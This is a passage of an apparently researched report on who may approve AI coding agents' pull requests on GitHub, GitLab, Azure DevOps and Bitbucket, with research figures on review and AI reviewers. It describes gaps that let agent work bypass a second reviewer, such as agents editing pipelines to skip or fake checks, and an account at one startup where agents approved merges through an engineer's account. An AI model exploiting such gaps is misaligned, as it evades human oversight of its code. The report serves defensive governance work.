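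"Undocumented" means that the platform's documentation of the feature does not answer the question. "Not checked" means that this report does not have the answer, though the platform may well have a rule. The GitLab answers are based on documentation that covers version 19.3. Microsoft's guide to branch policies is undated, but its latest announcements about Copilot in Azure DevOps are from August 2026.

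Of the three platforms with answers (all but Bitbucket), only GitHub has an approval rule written for coding agents. GitLab has rules about whose name goes on an agent's work, but applies its approval rules for people to that work. Azure DevOps uses rules written for people throughout.

On GitHub, Ben has to approve the pull request if Ana uses Copilot to write it, but Ana's own approval may be enough if she uses an outside agent with its own bot identity.

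### GitLab names the requester as the author

GitLab's agents run on its Duo Agent Platform, where a multi-step agent task is called a flow. When Ana starts a flow for the tax change, a service account, a bot identity, makes the commits and opens the merge request. But GitLab treats Ana as the merge request's author, according to GitLab's *Composite identity*. By default, authors can't approve their own merge requests, so Ben has to approve this one.

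GitLab's reason is that, for compliance purposes, "prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself". This contradicts the view that Ana can approve the change because the agent wrote it. GitLab cites four compliance frameworks, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which it says typically forbid one person from both writing a change and approving it for release. As a4al6a pointed out, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are less strict than this suggests.

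GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for the company's own developers, explains that if the service account were the author, Ana could approve the merge request herself, and the ban on self-approval would have no effect. Outside agents may open the same gap on GitHub.

When the agent pushes with ordinary Git commands, GitLab lists the service account as the commit's author and Ana, who asked for the change, as the committer. Ben can tell from the commits that an agent wrote the code, even though the merge request is in Ana's name. An auditor who searches merge requests by author wouldn't find the agent's work and would have to check the commits or the audit log. Since GitLab 19.3, the audit log has recorded an agent's action under the service account's name "on behalf of" the person.

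Under this composite identity, the agent gets the lower of the person's role and the service account's role. If Ana is a Maintainer, a senior role on GitLab, and the service account is a Developer, the agent works as a Developer.

A company can extend this treatment to outside agents. GitLab's guide recommends the composite identity for any AI activity that changes something on the platform, and links to an example for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. The agent's access token has to contain the ID of the person who made the request. An administrator has to set this up with code, because GitLab's settings pages lack the necessary options, and the agent's vendor has to pass on the right person's ID. The company can then bar that person from approving the agent's change, which GitHub has no documented way to do for outside agents.

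### Where the requester's name is missing

Scheduled automations on GitLab run with no human user, so the service account is both author and committer of the commits, and presumably the author of the merge request too. If Ana sets up a flow that updates tax rates every month, the documented rules don't stop her from approving its merge requests.

GitHub bars the person who created a Copilot automation from approving its pull requests, even if that person knows nothing about the task. GitLab doesn't bar anyone in this way, so a company that wants a second reader for scheduled work there should require two approvals for that work or name a reviewer who doesn't manage the schedule.

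The composite identity also doesn't apply to GitLab's Agentic Chat, whether Ana uses it on the website or in her code editor. Changes she makes with it probably appear under her own account. She would then still be the author, but the record wouldn't show that an agent had helped.

Companies that run GitLab on their own servers may have an older version. An earlier copy of the documentation from one such installation listed the service account as the primary author of an agent's activity and the person as the secondary author, an order GitLab has since reversed. Before relying on the ban, an administrator should start a harmless flow and check whose name appears on the merge request.

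### When Ben gives the agent instructions

Ana has an open pull request that changes a tax rate, and Ben asks the agent to apply the new rate to refunds too. On GitHub, the agent (Copilot) makes the last push, so Ben can approve the code he requested even if the repository requires the most recent push to be approved by someone other than whoever pushed it.

GitLab's "Prevent approvals by users who add commits" setting should stop Ben from approving the refund code. It excludes every committer, regardless of who pushed last, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, and GitLab lists Ben as the committer because he started this flow. Ana can't approve either because she is the author, so Carla or another colleague has to. The setting is off by default, and without it Ben can approve.

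Barring committers from approving a change also hinders ordinary work. A reviewer who corrects a typo on a colleague's branch becomes a committer and can no longer approve, which would often leave a team of two with no eligible approver.

The setting can also fail to block people who committed to the branch. If someone else rebases the branch (replays its commits on top of newer code), Git replaces the committer's name on each commit. GitLab warns that the original committers may then be able to approve. So if Carla rebased the merge request, Ben might be able to approve it again. When GitLab's own agent rebases through GitLab's API, GitLab lists the person the agent is working for as the committer.

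When an agent makes a commit through that interface instead of pushing it, GitLab may sign the commit and put its own name in the committer field. The approval check then uses the author's email address. If the author is the service account, the check might exclude the bot but not Ben. GitLab's guide doesn't explain this case.

The GitLab feature request *Add option to prevent merge request approval* proposes barring anyone who authored a commit in a merge request from approving it. Because rebasing doesn't change the author's name, this would close the first gap for handwritten code. It wouldn't help with agents, because their commits list the service account as the author.

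### How Ana could change GitLab's rules

GitLab's ban on authors approving their own work is weaker by default than GitHub's. A merge request's creator can override the ban by editing its approval rules, unless the company has turned on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests". GitLab makes Ana the author of the agent's work, so the ban applies to her, but without that setting she can exempt herself.

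The company should turn that setting on for its whole top-level group, so that Maintainers of single projects can't turn it off. Maintainers can still edit their project's approval rules, for example to lower the number of required approvals. Only an administrator of the whole GitLab installation can prevent that. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* describes the installation-wide settings, which are available to customers who run GitLab themselves or pay for GitLab Dedicated. These settings also include the bans on authors and committers approving a merge request.

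GitLab dismisses stale approvals by default, which is stricter than GitHub, where an administrator has to turn this on. GitLab compares the changes themselves, so a rebase that leaves them the same need not cancel approvals.

GitLab also has Code Owners, and a team can require their approval on a protected branch. After a new commit, a company can choose to remove only the approvals of owners whose files have changed. If Ben has approved the tax rate as a billing owner and Carla has approved the pipeline edit as a platform owner, and the agent then corrects the pipeline file, only Carla has to approve again. This saves Ben a second review, but he may not learn that the tests for his code have changed. Owners who commit to a merge request can't approve it if it affects files they own, so Ben should lose his approval if he had the agent rewrite billing code.

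In GitLab, a company can also require approvers to re-enter their password or sign in again through the company's login system, which helps against agents that use a person's account. An agent on Ben's machine might have an access token that lets it push code in his name, but it shouldn't have his password. The setting doesn't make Ben read the code, and he may find it tiresome if he approves ten merge requests a day.

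### GitLab's approval policies

Companies on GitLab's most expensive plan, Ultimate, can also write approval policies. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* describes them as rules in a file in a separate project, so an agent's merge request in the billing repository can't loosen them. A policy can require approval from chosen people, groups or roles when a security scan finds a problem, when a change adds software under an unwanted license, or on every merge request to a protected branch.

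No rule type checks whether an agent wrote the code. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes a customer on the Ultimate plan who wanted two human approvals for merge requests with commits from AI service accounts and one for all others. The request states that GitLab had no native way to do this. GitLab puts the service account's name on its own agents' commits, but an approval policy can't act on that information.

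A policy can single out merge requests with unsigned commits, but this is a poor substitute for identifying agents. It would cover merge requests from outside agents that can't sign and from developers who haven't set up signing, but miss those from agents that sign every commit.

Policies can also bar authors and committers from approving, but only on merge requests that violate the policy. For example, a policy that covers only unsigned commits doesn't stop them from approving a merge request whose commits are all signed. GitLab also doesn't enforce the restriction in warn mode, where a policy reports problems without blocking the merge. To bar Ana reliably, the company needs an active policy that covers every merge request.

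GitLab's policies offer some protection against an agent that weakens the pipeline. If a merge request removes a security scan that the policy names, GitLab requires an additional approval. But GitLab doesn't check whether a scan's report is genuine, so an edited pipeline could produce an empty report that the policy would treat as a clean result. The approval rule also covers only security scans, so the billing tests need a code owner.

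### What "requestor" means on Azure DevOps

In Azure Repos, the part of Azure DevOps that hosts code, reviewers vote on pull requests. Microsoft's guide to branch policies describes a setting called "Allow requestors to approve their own changes". The requestor here is the pull request's creator, so turning the setting off doesn't necessarily stop Ana from approving a change she asked an agent to write.

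The setting's command-line name, `creator-vote-counts`, makes this clear. The word "requestor" also predates coding agents. Microsoft was already using it in 2019, when it added an option to stop requestors from approving their own changes under a related policy.

If an outside agent opens the tax change under its own account, the agent is the requestor. With the setting off, the agent's vote wouldn't count, but Ana's would. A second setting excludes the vote of the most recent pusher, which is also the agent. Ana's vote could therefore be the only approval, and Ben wouldn't have to read the change. If Ana runs the agent under her own account, she is the requestor and Ben has to approve.

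Azure DevOps has a stricter setting for changes made in several pushes, "Require at least one approval on every iteration". Suppose Ana pushes a correction to the agent's branch, nobody approves it, and the agent pushes again. GitHub's most-recent-push setting would let Ana approve the change, because the agent pushed last. Under the Azure DevOps setting, her vote doesn't cover her own earlier push, so another person has to approve. The setting has no effect if Ana only gives the agent instructions, because it depends on who pushed.

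As on GitHub, requiring two approvals would bring Ben in, but a developer's own pull request would then need two colleagues.

### Which agents work in Azure Repos

Microsoft has fewer agents for Azure Repos than for GitHub. In June 2026, it acknowledged that it had spent several years encouraging customers to move their code to GitHub for its AI features, and that many of them weren't ready to move.

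Ana can start Copilot's coding agent from a task in Azure Boards, the work-tracking part of Azure DevOps. When Microsoft introduced this feature, the code had to be in a connected GitHub repository (Microsoft, 2025). The agent opens the pull request in a repository that the user selects (Hellem, 2026). GitHub's approval rules therefore apply to the pull request, even though the task began in Azure DevOps, and Ana would presumably count as the requester.

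One Copilot feature, Copilot Autofix, does write code in Azure Repos. It proposes corrections for security problems that the CodeQL scanner has found, so it couldn't have made the tax change. But suppose CodeQL finds that someone could attack the billing database through a customer's invoice number. Ana clicks "Generate fix", and Copilot opens a pull request with a correction that may cover several files. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning*, this pull request behaves like any other in Azure Repos.

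Microsoft doesn't state whether the creator of an Autofix pull request is Ana, who requested the fix, or a bot. If Ana is the creator, her vote doesn't count unless the company allows creators to approve their own pull requests. If a bot is the creator, she can both request the fix and approve it. Autofix is still in a limited preview, but companies with access can check the creator's name on their first Autofix pull request.

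Azure Repos administrators can also have new pull requests complete automatically by default, according to Microsoft's *Auto‑complete pull requests by default*. A pull request then merges as soon as it satisfies every policy, which makes the last vote more important. If Ana's vote is the last condition, the tax change merges when she casts it, and Ben has no chance to object afterwards.

### Path rules on Azure DevOps

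Azure DevOps can require reviewers by path without a CODEOWNERS file. An administrator adds people or groups under "Automatically included reviewers", lists the files they are responsible for, and chooses whether their approval is required or optional. The list is in the branch's settings, so an agent can't change it in a pull request.

For the tax change, the company would make one rule for the billing group and another for the platform group. Ben and Carla would each have to approve, as on GitHub. If the company requires only one group, it can set how many of that group's members must approve.

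Azure DevOps path patterns work differently from GitHub's, so a company that copies the patterns from its CODEOWNERS file could protect the wrong files. `/docs/*` also covers subfolders, and capitalization doesn't matter. Azure DevOps ignores any path that doesn't start with a slash or a wildcard, so `/billing/*;pipelines/*` protects the billing folder but not the pipelines folder.

If the rule lists a group, one member's approval is enough by default, and that member could be Ana. If it lists individuals, all of them have to approve. Under GitHub's CODEOWNERS, by contrast, one owner's approval is always enough. To make sure that Ben reads the agent's work, the company could list Ana and Ben separately for the billing folder and turn on the option that lets requestors approve their own changes under this rule. Both would then have to approve the pull request, no matter who opened it. Ana's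 approval of her own handwritten change would satisfy her part of this rule but wouldn't count toward the minimum number of reviewers, because Azure DevOps has a separate requestor setting for each policy.

With this setup, two named people review every billing change, and the company doesn't need a rule about agents. But nobody can merge billing code while either of them is on holiday.

### Builds that wait for a person

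Azure DevOps can make tests wait until someone starts them, but it doesn't distinguish between agents and people when doing so. A build validation policy runs a chosen pipeline on each pull request and can block the merge until the pipeline passes. The pipeline normally starts automatically when someone opens the pull request or pushes to it. If the administrator sets the trigger to "Manual", somebody has to start it.

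A manual trigger would delay Ben's handwritten changes as much as the agent's. GitHub's hold applies only to Copilot's work, but across the whole repository. An Azure DevOps build policy can apply to chosen paths, so the company could let tests start automatically for billing code and require a person to start them for changes to pipeline files.

This arrangement would not work for Ana's change, which includes both the billing file and the pipeline file. The billing file would start the automatic build, which might then use the edited pipeline file before anyone had read it. To prevent that, the manual trigger would have to cover every path. Even then, it would control only the builds that the policy starts. Any tests the company runs on every push to a development branch would still start when the agent pushed.

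GitLab pipelines can include manual jobs, which a person has to start. An approval policy ignores them until someone runs them, then checks the merge request again. A manual job is a weak barrier against an agent that can edit the pipeline file, since the agent could probably make the job automatic in the same merge request.

Some companies keep their code on GitHub but run their tests in Azure Pipelines, the automation service of Azure DevOps. GitHub's hold covers GitHub Actions workflows, so it may not stop these tests. Azure Pipelines has its own safeguard for GitHub repositories, which waits for a team member to comment on the pull request before running the tests.

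In mid-2026, Microsoft let administrators set this requirement separately for forks and for branches in the same repository. Microsoft's *Copilot code reviews, GitHub Copilot autofix, and Apple Silicon* shows an example that requires comments only for forks. That is reasonable if outsiders are the main worry, but Copilot pushes to a branch in the main repository, so its code could run in Azure Pipelines before anyone had looked at it. A company that wants someone to look at the code before the tests run needs the requirement for both.

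### The same AI reviewer with and without a vote

Copilot code review works in both GitHub and Azure Repos. Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number. In Azure Repos, Copilot comments but never approves or requests changes, according to InfoQ's *Copilot Code Review Reaches Azure Repos* (2026), so it can't satisfy a policy that requires reviewers.

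A company that moves from Azure Repos to GitHub should therefore decide whether it wants Copilot to have a vote.

Copilot's comments may still block a merge in Azure Repos, which has a policy that prevents merging until someone has resolved every comment. If that policy covers Copilot's comments, as it probably does, Ana would have to resolve a warning about the tax rate before merging, but she could do so without changing the code.

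In Azure Repos, companies can set a branch policy that has Copilot automatically review each new pull request, including drafts. Microsoft's *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos (public preview)* (2026) presents this as a way to make sure a review happens. Copilot reviews the pull request when it opens but doesn't review new commits unless someone asks, so if the coding agent pushes four more versions, Copilot may have reviewed only the first.

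During the preview, Copilot doesn't review pull requests with more than 100 changed files, and it runs at most five reviews at a time for an organization. Teams whose agents open many pull requests at once would have to wait for reviews.

It is less clear whether a review from one of GitLab's own AI reviewers can count toward the required number of approvals. GitLab's developer guide mentions that a person can request reviews from two AI service accounts at once, and its settings page gives advice to teams that automate approvals, but neither answers this question. These accounts have the Developer role, so a policy that accepts approval from any Developer might accept theirs. A company that wants only people to approve should name a group without bots as the approvers.

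GitLab also warns that when several AI features share a service account, the same account may appear to both create and review a merge request. An auditor would then have trouble telling whether two different agents were involved.

### Who can override the rules

Azure DevOps has two permissions for bypassing branch policies. One lets its holder complete a pull request that doesn't satisfy the policies, and the other lets its holder push straight to a protected branch. The company can grant either to a person or a group, for a project, a repository or a single branch. The push permission is the more dangerous one for Ana to have if an agent works under her account.

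Azure DevOps still checks the policies when someone with a bypass permission completes a pull request. It shows the failures but doesn't block the merge. This is closer to GitHub's ordinary bypass than to its exemption.

GitLab lets companies exempt people, groups, roles, access tokens and service accounts from an approval policy. People must give a reason when they bypass the policy, and GitLab logs each bypass. GitLab added the exceptions for service accounts and access tokens in version 18.2 to allow jobs such as automatic version updates, according to *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*. If a company exempted a coding agent's account to get one version update through, the policy might no longer apply to that agent's other work.

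### What the controls cost

The price of requiring a second reviewer differs between the platforms. GitLab offers its approval settings and the composite identity only on the Premium and Ultimate plans, so a company on the free plan can't use them to require Ben's approval. Approval policies are available only on Ultimate.

Microsoft's guide mentions no paid plan for branch policies, but the AI features cost extra. Companies don't need a GitHub Copilot license to use Copilot code review in Azure Repos, but they pay for each review, according to GitHub (2026). Charges take up to two days to appear, so a company that turned on automatic reviews for a busy team of agents could run up two days of charges before it saw any of them. A budget alert doesn't stop further reviews. Copilot Autofix requires a license for GitHub Advanced Security for Azure DevOps, plus a charge for each fix, according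 to Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for GitHub Advanced Security for Azure DevOps* (2026).

### What a team on Bitbucket has to find out

Bitbucket's conditions for merging are called "merge checks", and teams can list default reviewers for new pull requests. rohan_martin's complaint that he couldn't merge his own work suggests that Bitbucket doesn't count an author's approval. But his code was handwritten, so the complaint doesn't show how Bitbucket treats a pull request from an agent.

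A team should first find out whether its Bitbucket plan enforces merge checks or only displays a warning when one fails. If it only warns, Ana can merge the tax change even if a check fails. The team should also find out whether Bitbucket can require an owner's approval for chosen paths, and whether its plan includes that feature.

Who can approve the change also depends on which account Rovo Dev, Atlassian's coding agent, uses to open the pull request. If Ana is the author and Bitbucket doesn't count authors' approvals, Ben has to approve. If a bot is the author, Ana may be able to approve the change herself, unless Atlassian has a rule against it. Ana can test this in a few minutes by asking Rovo Dev to correct a spelling mistake, then approving the pull request and trying to merge it.

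## What the evidence shows about approvals of agent pull requests

That test would show Ana whether Bitbucket counts her approval, but not whether her approval stops mistakes. The dispute over who should approve depends partly on which mistakes a requester, a colleague or an AI reviewer catches. The available evidence comes from public repositories, tests of AI reviewers and a few companies' accounts of their own work.

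### Who reviews and merges agents' work in public

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of agent pull requests that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub in 2025. It covers 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (*VeeReview*, 2026). Agents are identified by their bot accounts, labels added by agent platforms and commit metadata (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). Researchers usually work with a smaller set that includes reviews and comments. It has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two-thirds of these pull requests and Claude Code only 459, so averages across the smaller set mostly reflect Codex.

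In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of the agent pull requests in this smaller set, reviews only from AI on 23%, and some human participation on 16%. People's pull requests got about as much human attention in repositories that had both kinds, so these figures don't show that agents' work in particular was neglected.

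| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the comparison | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviews only from AI | 41% | 35% |
| Some human participation | 30% | 31% |

About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by humans. The comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which don't show that anyone read the code.

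The figures can also miss real reviews, because Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read it carefully and approved it. They also include pull requests that nobody merged, so the share of merged pull requests that had no human review could be higher or lower than these figures.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. AI-generated code also seems to take people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

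*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. This is only a rough guide to how often requesters merge the work they asked for. The 77.5% includes changes that Ana's agent submits under her account and she merges, but not pull requests that Copilot opens for her and she merges, because the accounts differ. A person who merges their own pull request may also have had a colleague's approval first.

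### What an approval changes

Projects merge agent pull requests less often than human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 31,268 closed agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset were merged, compared with 82.8% of 6,135 human ones. The gap can be much wider in individual projects. In five repositories where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin, maintainers merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026).

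That gap almost disappears among pull requests approved by somebody other than the author. Maintainers merged 95% of the agent ones and 96% of the human ones. Without such an approval, 61% of human pull requests were still merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of agent pull requests.

An agent's pull request therefore depended much more on approval than a person's did. But in this comparison, a third party is any account other than the author's. If Devin opened a pull request under its own account, the developer who asked for it would count as a third party, so these figures can't separate Ana's approval from Ben's.

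A missing approval doesn't show that the reviewer found a mistake. In the open source project crewAI, an agent's performance fix stalled while waiting for approval. Four weeks later, a developer opened a pull request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without any inline review comments. So researchers can't treat the number of rejections as the number of bugs reviewers caught.

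### Reverts and defects after the merge

Reverts, which undo a merged change, are a better sign that something got past the reviewers. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 26,283 merged pull requests and the 90 days after each merge. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the rate of human-written ones, and Devin's at about 1.3 times that rate. The revert rates for the other three agents, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, didn't differ clearly from the human rate.

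Codex's low revert rate doesn't show that its pull requests had better reviewers, because developers may give Codex easier tasks or use it more in projects where few people would notice a bug. Revert counts also exclude bugs that developers fix with a new commit. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agent code less often than human code. They also found that developers modify agent code more often to correct it than to adapt it to new needs, while the opposite is true of human code.

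In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a tool that scans code for quality problems, on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. Most of the problems these fixes introduced were code smells, signs of poor design that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were rarer but often severe. The researchers concluded that a merge is not reliable evidence of good code.

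Many studies don't follow the code after it is merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), for example, focuses on whether and how quickly projects merge agents' pull requests, and doesn't include reverts in its main outcomes.

### What public repositories can't show

None of these figures separates projects that require an approval from projects that leave it optional. Someone who merges an agent's work unread in a hobby project may be breaking no rule, but GitHub would block the same merge at Ana's company. The public figures therefore describe what people do when they often have a choice, which people at a company with enforced rules don't have.

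Researchers also miss agents that leave no visible mark. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. It counts 10,779 from disclosed agents and 27,842 from undisclosed, or "silent", agents, which account for almost three-quarters of the agent total. Projects merged 87% of the silent ones, 76% of the disclosed ones and 79% of the human ones. Within the same repository, and after adjusting for size and other differences, both kinds of agent pull request were merged less often than human ones, but the gap was smaller for silent agents. A study that relies on visible marks would leave out most of the agent pull requests and understate how often they are merged.

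It is also hard to compare agent pull requests fairly with human ones. *VeeReview* tried to match a sample of 3,760 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, but found no suitable match for 2,194 of them.

### A startup that enforced a second approval

One company has published figures from before and after it enforced such a rule. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. The team merged 786 pull requests between July and October 2026, and Manji links 84% of them to agents.

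Until late September, administrators could merge without an approval. Leaving out a bot that updates dependencies, 264 of the 391 merges in that period had no prior approval from anyone but the author. From 3 October, GitHub enforced the approval rule for everyone, and all 263 merges into the main branch had an approval from another account and a passing test on the exact version merged. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 merges a second person decided to approve.

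Reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the team began working under the rule, up from 2.7%. They may have read more carefully, but the kind of work changed in the same weeks, and Manji doesn't treat the figure as a measure of how closely anyone read.

Manji also asked the other two engineers how they review agents' work. One reads a good part of each change but not every line. Review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer checks their findings and decides whether to approve. Manji notes that someone who works this way may miss whatever the agents missed.

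Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as boundary values or real data. One found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Both saw little value in only reading the changed lines or confirming what the automated tests already showed. On the tax change, Ben would probably learn more by running a few invoices from before and after the changeover date than by rereading the code.

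Two engineers who report to their interviewer are weak evidence of how developers work in general, but other reports also describe partial reading. Anthropic wrote in March that customers had told it many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". ITPro reports that half of developers skip checking AI-generated code because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. Neither is a careful survey. Anthropic was launching a product to solve the problem it described, and ITPro gives its figure in one line without saying who was asked.

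### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

The evidence on AI reviewers is better, because researchers can give several of them the same code. GitHub's benchmark, ReviewBench, has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). GitHub compiled a list of known problems in these pull requests from human reviews, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. The main score is recall, the share of those problems a reviewer finds. The benchmark also measures precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct.

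Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that GitHub tested whether two models review code better than one. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs and missed about a third. The best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

GitHub also ran live experiments on the three tiers of Copilot code review. It tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

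| Tier | AI reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, which vote on findings | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight, plus one that checks and combines their findings | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest precision, but 25% of its comments were still false alarms. The estimates of how many issues each tier caught are less certain. In an earlier live test of Lite, GitHub judged how much Lite had caught by how much human review was still needed afterwards. If GitHub used the same method for the three tiers, a bug that both Copilot and the human reviewers missed wouldn't lower the score.

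Help Net Security reports no human score on ReviewBench, so the results don't show whether Ben would catch more or less than 66% of the critical bugs. GitHub also gave the benchmark a smaller share of tiny, single-file changes than developers usually submit. Supporters of machine approval most want machines to approve these changes, and a reviewer could do better or worse on them.

### Why finding bugs is different from approving correctly

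ReviewBench scores a reviewer's findings, but an approval covers the whole pull request, including any bugs the reviewer missed. Suppose the tax change contains three serious bugs and Copilot finds two. Its recall is 67%, slightly higher than the pair of models' recall. Ana has both bugs fixed, Copilot finds nothing else and approves the pull request, and the third bug goes into the main branch.

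The share of correct approvals can be misleading too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug, and an AI reviewer stops 13 of them and approves everything else. More than 99% of its 987 approvals are correct, but it has approved seven of the 20 pull requests with serious bugs. A company deciding whether to count machine approvals needs to know how many bad pull requests the reviewer approves and how many good ones it holds up.

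A reviewer may also have to reject code that has no bugs, as Toub did with Copilot's change to .NET's search patterns. Testing an AI reviewer against a list of known bugs wouldn't show whether it would have rejected that change.

Reviewers can also find a problem and approve the pull request anyway. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved two agent pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A test that measures only whether reviewers find bugs would miss this failure.

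### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose agents write 100 serious bugs and the first reviewer misses 34, about as many as GitHub's pair of models would miss. A second reviewer, working alone, would catch 50 of the 100. The second reviewer's contribution is the number of those 50 that the first reviewer missed.

If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second is as likely to catch a bug the first missed as any other bug. The second reviewer then catches half of the 34 bugs the first missed, leaving 17. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the first reviewer has already found all 50 bugs that the second catches, so all 34 remain.

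| How the misses overlap | How many of the 34 the second reviewer catches | Serious bugs left |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 17 | 17 |
| The second reviewer catches a third of what the first missed | About 11 | About 23 |
| They coincide as much as possible | 0 | 34 |

The middle row has some support from Anthropic. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*, Anthropic looked back at the production bugs behind past outages of claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and its analyses suggested that automated review caught about a third. Those bugs had presumably got past the company's checks at the time. But this is a second-hand account of a company's own estimate, and bugs that cause outages may differ from other serious bugs.

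GitHub's results also suggest that AI reviewers often miss the same bugs. If two reviewers each caught 61% of bugs and their misses were independent, they would catch about 85% together, but GitHub's two models caught only 66%. This comparison overstates the overlap because the two models together had the same $3 budget as the single-model setup.

The author's and reviewer's blind spots probably overlap most when a model reviews its own work. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) explains that a model's review is limited by the same training data and blind spots that led to its mistakes. GitHub's feature, called Rubber Duck, therefore has a GPT model critique a Claude model's work. Adding this reviewer raised Claude Sonnet's score by 3.8% on difficult coding tasks involving at least three files.

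People can also miss the same bugs, for example when Ben knows only what Ana wrote in the description. If he knows the tax rules himself, or tests the code with real invoices, he might catch more than half of the bugs Ana missed, leaving fewer than 17. Likewise, an AI reviewer that found fewer bugs than Ben overall could still add more to Ana's review than he does, if it caught more of the bugs she missed.

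### Why Anthropic's figures don't settle the question

Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September 2026 as in June, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. These are good results if they hold up, but they don't show what Claude's approvals contributed.

The total number of reverts may even have risen. For example, a team that reverted 5% of the 1,000 pull requests it merged in June and 3% of the 2,000 it merged in September would go from 50 reverts to 60. The share of pull requests reverted can also fall because the team splits its work into smaller pull requests or corrects mistakes with new commits instead of reverting.

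The figures also compare one team at two times, and other things may have changed between June and September, such as the models that wrote the code. AI review was not new to the company, since Anthropic had said in March that its review agents already ran on nearly every pull request. Because its internal rules still call for one or two people on many changes, the results mix Claude's approvals with human ones. To isolate the effect of Claude's approvals, Anthropic would have to compare similar pull requests from the same months, some approved by Claude alone and some by a person.

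Honeycomb had a less encouraging result. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and that by June 2026 AI wrote at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, because Anthropic counted reverts rather than incidents. Neither account includes a test of an approval rule.

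### An experiment that would compare the rules

No published experiment seems to apply different approval rules to similar agent pull requests and compare what gets merged. Researchers could do part of this cheaply in a test repository. They could prepare 200 agent pull requests, put a serious bug in half of them, and ask the requester, a colleague and an AI reviewer to decide separately whether to approve each one.

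The 100 sound pull requests would show how often each reviewer delays good work. The 100 with bugs would show how many bugs each reviewer misses and, more usefully, how many both miss. Some of the bugs should come from incomplete requests to the agent, because the requester and a colleague are most likely to differ on those.

This wouldn't show how people behave once a rule is in force. Ana may read less carefully if she knows that Ben will check the code after her, and so may Ben if Copilot has already approved it. A live trial would have to include these effects. Companies could assign repositories at random to one of four rules for several months: approval by the requester, by a colleague, by an AI reviewer, or by both the requester and an AI reviewer. Researchers would then count reverts and serious bugs within 90 days, along with the time spent reviewing and waiting. Whoever judged the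 bugs shouldn't know which rule had applied. People would also have to approve through accounts that no agent could use, as Bashi AI's experience suggests.

The trial would have to be large because reverts are uncommon. If 3% of pull requests were reverted under one rule and 2% under another, researchers would need about 3,800 pull requests under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if pull requests from the same repository tended to have similar results. A team that opens 50 agent pull requests a week would take almost six years to supply enough for all four rules. GitHub could collect that many much faster, but its customers would have to let it vary who may approve their code.
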